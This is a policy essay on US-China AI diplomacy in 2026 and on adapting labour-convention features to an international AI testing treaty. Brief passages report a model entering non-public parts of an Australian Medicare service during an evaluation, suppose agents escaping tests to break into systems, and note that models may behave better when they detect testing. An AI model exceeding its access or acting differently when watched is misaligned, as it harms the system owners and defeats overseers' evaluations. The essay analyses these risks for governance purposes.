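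Trump restated that position on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024, under President Biden, but ratification looks very unlikely while Trump is in office.

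### China's rules and its plans for a world body

At the national level, China regulates AI more heavily than the United States. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules on content, training data and users' rights. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content.

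China's rules show that a government can require checks before release without waiting for its main rival to do the same. But the checks are largely about political control. A model can fail for producing content that the Communist Party considers subversive, and passing does not show that the model would refuse to help with a cyberattack. China's official AI safety framework discusses misuse and loss of control, but it is not binding.

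The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention have similar exemptions for research. This is a serious gap in frontier safety, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. OpenAI has said that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

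China presents itself abroad as the supporter of common rules. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in the city. At the same conference a year later, President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards. China also formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

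A partnership with 28 countries could help spread Chinese technology and standards, but few of those countries are likely to train frontier models. Xi's support for common rules also requires little of China while the United States rejects them.

Quartz (2026) reported in July that the US government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that Chinese officials were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's most capable models. These measures would restrict who can use a model without setting requirements for how carefully its developer tests it.

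### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the US and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed to restart it when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments described the plan differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", while China's foreign ministry confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

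The clearest commitments came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House published nearly the same terms but called the technology "super intelligence". When both sides publish the same promise, either can later hold the other to it, at least politically.

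Neither government has said publicly which incidents the promise covers, who will staff the channel or what a country must do after an alert. EconoTimes quotes Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the next exchange.

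Bessent hoped the dialogue would go further. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the talks did not include that expectation.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human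 control, but it records no agreement to do so.

The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's remark about human control is compatible with this but much less precise. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

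| Meeting | Outcome | Who announced it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks between the governments on AI | Both | Commitment to talk |
| Washington, September | An AI dialogue, continuing in November | Both | Commitment to talk |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents | Both | Commitment without published thresholds or duties |
| Washington, September | Joint prevention of the misuse of AI | China's foreign minister | General aim |
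| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | Statement without a definition |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent | Reported understanding without published details |

None of these outcomes is a treaty that either country must ratify, and none requires a change in national law. They can be judged only by what the two governments do in practice, and the first real evidence will come when one of them has an embarrassing incident to report.

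An incident channel requires little of each country, but the two governments were moving further apart on limits to capability. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead.

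Even the channel will need competent officials to support it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process". If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers tomorrow, officials in Washington might have a way to warn Beijing, but no published rule establishes whether they would have to, or how soon.

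## Which features of labour conventions could work for AI

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents but have not agreed on any rule to prevent them. Labour conventions offer tested ways to write and enforce such a rule, but they worked under particular conditions, only some of which apply to AI.

### AI compared with hours, child labour and matches

The table compares AI with the subjects of three well-documented labour treaties. "Harder" means that the condition makes AI harder to govern.

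| Condition | Than working hours | Than child labour | Than white phosphorus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors that matter | Easier | Much easier | About the same |
| Who bears the harm | Easier | Easier | Easier |
| Whether a violation can be seen | Mixed | Easier | Much harder |
| Whether a safer substitute exists | Harder | Harder | Much harder |
| Gain from breaking the rule | Harder | Harder | Harder |
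| Military value | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Speed of change | Harder | Harder | Harder |

AI standards have an advantage over labour conventions because they involve fewer actors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. By contrast, a government trying to end child labour may have to reach millions of family farms.

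When so few actors matter, though, it is harder to do without any one of them. The treaty on matches spread for years without Sweden or Japan, but an AI treaty without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

AI's dangers also cross borders, and an agent that escapes from a test can attack computers at home as well as abroad. A government that breaks an AI safety rule endangers its own people too, so it has some reason to comply even when nobody is checking, provided it believes in the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that several contrast today's disagreement about AI risks with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima.

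Inspectors can find a large AI site more easily than a child working on a remote farm. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But satellite images do not show what the chips are doing, so inspectors have no equivalent of the simple chemical test for banned matches.

AI also has no equivalent of the safer match, which did the same job as the poisonous one. Smaller and more specialised models can replace frontier models for some purposes, but nobody can yet build an equally capable model and show that it is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the British government's AI safety institute as saying that tests could not certify a system as safe.

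AI's military value may be the greatest difficulty in adapting these features. Making matches more poisonous gives an army no advantage. Longer working hours can help a country at war, but only indirectly, and that help is presumably why the hours convention had an emergency clause. A frontier model that finds software faults for a bank can also find them in an enemy's network, so a government cannot easily give up the military use while keeping the commercial one.

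### Does a small lead decide everything?

The adoption model assumes that a country's loss from adopting a rule shrinks steadily as its rivals adopt it too. That is reasonable for textiles, because one mill that works long hours can take only some of its competitors' orders. The assumption would be wrong for AI if the first state to build a far more capable system could dominate all the others, because a country could then lose as much to one rival outside the treaty as to ten.

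Take the waiting country, for which the rule brings a benefit b of 6 and costs c, or 4, to apply. Suppose it has a single rival that has promised to comply but will secretly break the rule with probability p. If the country would lose D when that happened, it should join only if

b − c − pD > 0, which means p < 2/D

With D at 5, as in the earlier example, the country can accept up to a 40 per cent chance that its rival will cheat. If cheating would give the rival a permanent advantage and D is 100, the country can accept only a 2 per cent chance. No system of labour inspection has come close to providing that much assurance.

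*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the possibility of a decisive advantage as a key issue, and warns that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares coordination failures in labour markets and AI, accepts that the race may be winner-takes-all. But it says even a decisive lead could be temporary, because rivals may steal the technology or discover it themselves.

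The danger of AI itself could also make racing less attractive. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both. Depending on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, and on how far apart they are, the model produces four situations:

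- Both states pause, because the danger outweighs anything they could win.
- Both would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will race. This is the assurance game again.
- The leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.
- Both race, because each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe.

A much simpler calculation gives winning safely a value of 1, pausing 0 and a catastrophe −C. If racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, even a state certain to win would race only if 0.85 − 0.15C were above zero, so it would pause if it thought a catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory was good. In the full model, racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level, and a smaller prize for the winner makes a joint pause easier. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now, but that this room is growing as more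 people take the danger seriously.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a compatible result for two competing companies, and think it might also apply to the United States and China. The companies race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back without any treaty when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects of the other, and an agreement could help most there. Holding back becomes harder if companies can hide their newest models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

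Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Even if they are right, restraint may not stay rational for long. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it had been learning much of what it knew from the leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a secret advance would take less than six months. This leaves the other side less and less time to respond, and it has to spend more on monitoring.

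In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The figures are illustrative, but they are a reason for caution about schemes such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause.

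The threshold model may fit a duty to test AI systems. Testing might delay each release by a few weeks and lose a developer some customers, but that loss shrinks as more rivals accept the same duty. The winner-takes-all view may fit a limit on capability, if a developer that cheats could gain a lasting advantage. An AI convention should therefore begin with testing, where partial membership is useful and some cheating is tolerable.

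### Treaties in years, models in months

| Convention | Adopted | Years to entry into force | Years to 50 ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours (No. 1) | 1919 | 1.5 | More than 18 |
| Minimum age (No. 138) | 1973 | 3.0 | More than 21 |
| General safety (No. 155) | 1981 | 2.1 | More than 19 |
| Major industrial accidents (No. 174) | 1993 | 3.5 | Not reached |
| Worst forms of child labour (No. 182) | 1999 | 1.4 | Less than 2 |
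| Maritime Labour Convention | 2006 | 7.5 | About 8 |
| Safety framework (No. 187) | 2006 | 2.7 | Less than 16 |

All of these conventions except the maritime one needed only two ratifications to enter into force, so taking effect quickly does not mean that a convention was widely accepted. The table also leaves out drafting time, which was about three years for the platform work convention.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 that November and GPT-5.2 in December, and developers have released models at least as often in 2026. At one model every two months, a company would release about eight models between the adoption of the fastest convention in the table and its entry into force, and 45 over the same period for the maritime convention.

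The speed of climate treaties has varied widely. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The Paris Agreement took effect less than 11 months after its adoption in December 2015, but Cihon and colleagues point out that negotiators had weakened it considerably so that the United States could join. In the scenario Gan uses, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If governments waited for the first of those events before adopting a treaty, it might take effect just after the second.

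States can shorten the wait for a treaty to take effect by agreeing to apply it provisionally from the day they sign, where their constitutions allow. They can also pass the domestic law before joining the treaty, as Britain did with its ban on white phosphorus matches. But the treaty's text must not depend on the details of current models, because those will have changed before most parliaments vote.

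### An illustrative AI convention: the first duty

The illustrative convention below is built mostly from parts that states have already tried. Its first duty is a narrow one, requiring each member to ensure that nobody on its territory trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations outside a registered data centre, or connects such a model to the internet before independent testers have checked it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and copying itself.

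This covers models that a company uses only internally, which existing laws partly exempt. It does not limit capability. Like the match ban, it gives inspectors yes-or-no questions, such as whether the data centre was registered and whether the testers had finished before the developer connected the model.

Most published proposals set a lower threshold. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ calculations. A lower threshold covers more models but is harder to police. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that 16 H100 chips can perform 10²² calculations in about a week. At that rate, training would take roughly this long:

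| Threshold | 1,000 chips (about 1 megawatt) | 10,000 chips (about 10 megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 11 days | 1 day |
| 10²⁵ | 16 weeks | 11 days |
| 10²⁶ | 3 years | 16 weeks |

Satellites might miss a site with 1,000 chips. Such a site would need three years to break the 10²⁶ rule, but less than two weeks to break a 10²⁴ rule. Newer chips shorten these times. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, so members would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would make a hidden site more useful.

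Developers would be most likely to evade the duty by stopping just below the threshold and then improving the model with further training. The convention should therefore count all the computing power used on a model and any earlier model it was built from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* partly addresses this problem with a separate limit of 10²³ on further training of models that existed before the agreement.

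### Who would have to join

The Maritime Labour Convention took effect once 30 states with a third of the world's shipping tonnage had ratified it. An AI convention could use computing capacity instead of tonnage, but capacity is far more concentrated. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the United States has 70 per cent of it, China 10 per cent, ten other states with large data centres 15 per cent together, and everyone else 5 per cent. In the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, China has 1.12 million chips, or 5.5 per cent, but another 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners, so China's share could be higher.

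| Share required | Possible without the United States? | Possible without China? | Possible without the ten other states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | No | No | No |

On these figures, even the maritime convention's one-third requirement would give the United States a veto. A 95 per cent requirement would also give China a veto, and the ten other states could block the treaty if they acted together. It might also be impossible to show that members had reached 95 per cent, because nobody knows who owns some of the chips.

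The illustrative convention therefore requires at least ten states with 80 per cent of capacity. To reach that share, the United States needs partners with another 10 per cent, such as Britain, Japan and several EU countries, but it does not need China. American companies would have to pay for testing while Chinese companies might not. That is tolerable for a testing rule but probably not for a limit on capability.

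Limits on capability would come in a second stage that names both the United States and China and takes effect for both on the same day. This is conditional ratification, with a common start date to prevent the kind of deadlock that arose between France and Britain. The offer would lapse after a year, so that neither government could keep claiming credit for a promise that required nothing of it.

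*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests what the second stage might contain. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. She wants the two countries to agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, rather than a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. If those signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop.

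The first stage could not begin today, because President Trump opposes global AI rules, but other states could apply it among themselves in the meantime. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration in September calling for binding international oversight of frontier models. The signatories have little of the computing capacity for AI but many of its customers.

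Governments might try to evade the entry rule by disputing whose chips count. For example, the United States and the host country could both claim an American company's data centre in the Gulf. A shared register that counts chips by physical location would settle most of these disputes. But a developer could then move its chips to a country outside the convention, so the convention also needs power over what enters its members' markets.

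### Inspection and access to markets

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring the chips in registered data centres, registering newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible, partly because so few factories make the chips. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a site. Finding hidden sites is the weak point. Epoch AI has located data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

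Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But inspection can reveal commercial and military secrets, which is one reason arms control is rare. Under the illustrative convention, inspectors from an international body would check the register, the chips' power use and the internet connection. They could also rerun a small part of a training run to check whether the developer had described it honestly, but they would not take copies of the model.

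A dishonest developer could show the testers one model and use another, just as a ship could show inspectors false records of seafarers' rest. The developer's own staff would often know the truth, so the convention would let them complain directly to the international body and require governments to protect them. Even with these protections, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, a problem ship inspectors don't face.

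Models from outside the convention would get no more favourable treatment. A company in a member state could host or sell such a model above the threshold only if the model had passed the same tests. Members could also retest each other's models if they had reason to doubt a certificate, just as ports examine ships whose flag states hardly inspect them.

Equal treatment works less well for models than for ships. A ship has to come into port, but anyone can download a published model or use a foreign service over the internet. Equal treatment would therefore affect large commercial services much more than a small group running its own copy.

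Control over chips and cloud services would give the convention more force. Members would refuse to sell advanced chips, or rent large amounts of computing power, to developers that rejected the tests. Cloud companies would have to identify their largest customers, as banks do. Developers would most likely try to evade these controls by having a shell company rent capacity for them, or several that each rent too little to attract attention.

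In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. In the adoption model, such a threat raises the penalty for staying out. But the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and it cannot threaten a penalty that is already in place. It could instead offer to relax the restrictions, much as it rewarded Cambodia with larger quotas. That might work better, although Amodei wants to keep the controls. Both the threat and the offer will become less effective as China makes more of its own chips.

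### Amendments, emergencies and disputes

A technical committee would need to change the compute threshold and the list of tests much faster than states can amend the maritime convention. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold once a year, and others suggest every couple of months.

The illustrative convention keeps the Maritime Labour Convention's rule that an amendment takes effect unless enough states object, but shortens the objection period from two years to 60 days. This route covers only the threshold and the tests, because governments are unlikely to accept new duties on 60 days' notice. Developers would probably lobby the committee to drop awkward tests, so a change that weakens the rules would need a vote of all the members.

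An emergency clause would let a government suspend the wait for testing if, for example, it needed a new model to stop a cyberattack already under way. Unlike the hours convention, the clause would require the government to notify the other members within two days and give its reasons, and would end the suspension after 30 days unless they voted to extend it. Inspections would continue throughout.

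Governments would be tempted to treat a rival's progress as the emergency. The text would explicitly rule that out, but a government that considered AI essential to its security might do it anyway. It may be safer to let such a government leave openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that has started building one.

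That is much shorter than the hours convention's ten years, and a state that prepared in secret before giving notice would leave the others little time to respond. But the American lead over China is only about seven months, by the estimate Finke uses, and no government with such a small lead is likely to bind itself for a decade.

Members would also need a way to settle disputes over what the convention means. The ILO's dispute over the right to strike took decades to reach a court. A standing panel of lawyers and engineers could rule within 30 days on questions such as whether a test was independent, and its rulings would bind members unless a court overturned them. The panel would need the power to rule even if a government refused to take part, as the ILO's employers did in 2012. If a government ignored a ruling, other members could stop accepting its certificates.

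### How published proposals differ

The closest published proposal is the conditional AI safety treaty of Scholefield and colleagues. It too uses a compute threshold and requires outside tests during development, along with audits of each developer's security and management. Public AI safety institutes would set the threshold and judge the results. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused.

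The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is stronger than the illustrative convention because it includes the power to stop a model. The convention requires testing but leaves each government to act on the results until the second stage. The power to stop a model also makes the treaty harder to join, because a government would be letting officials halt a project of great commercial and military value on the basis of tests that cannot yet show whether a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, and that it would ideally include military models.

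Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying whole countries instead of individual models. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, an international organisation would check whether each state enforced common standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would need fewer inspectors and give governments a strong reason to supervise their own developers. But a careless company could go unnoticed in a certified country, and careful companies in an uncertified country would face the same trade restrictions as careless ones. Regulators could combine the two approaches by borrowing from shipping, where port authorities rely on the home state's certificate at first but keep the right to examine the ship.

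Other proposals go much further. Some would allow the most powerful models only in a joint international laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap the computing power used in training and monitor runs above 10²² floating-point operations, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Such strict measures make most sense if a single secret breakthrough could be decisive, but states would then also have the most to fear from a rival that cheats.

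Governments disagree about whether to build a new organisation. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN in September that it was too late to call for a halt. He suggested exploring a UN framework convention, which would set general principles first and details later. He also suggested exploring an institution that could do for AI some of what existing bodies do for telecommunications and nuclear energy. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report written largely by Chinese institutions, also favours a system centred on the UN.

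Cihon and colleagues argue that a central organisation would have more political weight than a collection of small ones, and that poorer states could afford to take part because they would not have to send experts to a dozen meetings. But they warn that it could be slow to create, and that companies could capture it more easily by lobbying in one place. They cite the ILO as a warning, because it had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s. They also point out that a treaty with strict rules tends to attract fewer members. The illustrative convention is meant to avoid a choice between strict rules and wide membership by starting with a modest duty for many states and adding strict limits for the two that matter most.

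### Whether another precedent fits better

Many researchers use nuclear arms control, rather than labour conventions, as a model for AI. Nuclear treaties were made between rivals who feared destruction, and states let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings, while labour conventions have no comparable features. Controlling chips also resembles controlling uranium, since a state needs physical supplies of one to build dangerous AI and of the other to build nuclear weapons.

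According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear comparison argue that software is easier to copy and hide than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that AI has countless ordinary uses. They also doubt that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could keep up with the technology, and note that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Hatz accepts many of these differences but thinks the history is still useful, partly because it shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. One study in her review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could easily see a treaty weighted by computing capacity and backed by American chip controls the same way.

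Aviation is a more encouraging model for ordinary safety work. Researchers draw on it for certification, independent oversight and the reporting of accidents and near misses. But an airliner changes little after certification, whereas a developer can alter an AI model every week. AI developers may also believe that the first to build a better system will gain global dominance, a belief that airlines do not usually hold about aircraft.

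Other researchers argue that no single institution is a suitable template and expect several overlapping ones. That seems right, because the two stages of the illustrative convention raise different problems. Testing models before they reach the internet mostly requires getting many governments to apply a common standard honestly, and the maritime convention is a good guide for that. Limiting what the United States and China may build is closer to arms control, because it requires reassuring two military rivals that neither is secretly preparing to overtake the other, which labour inspectors have never had to do.
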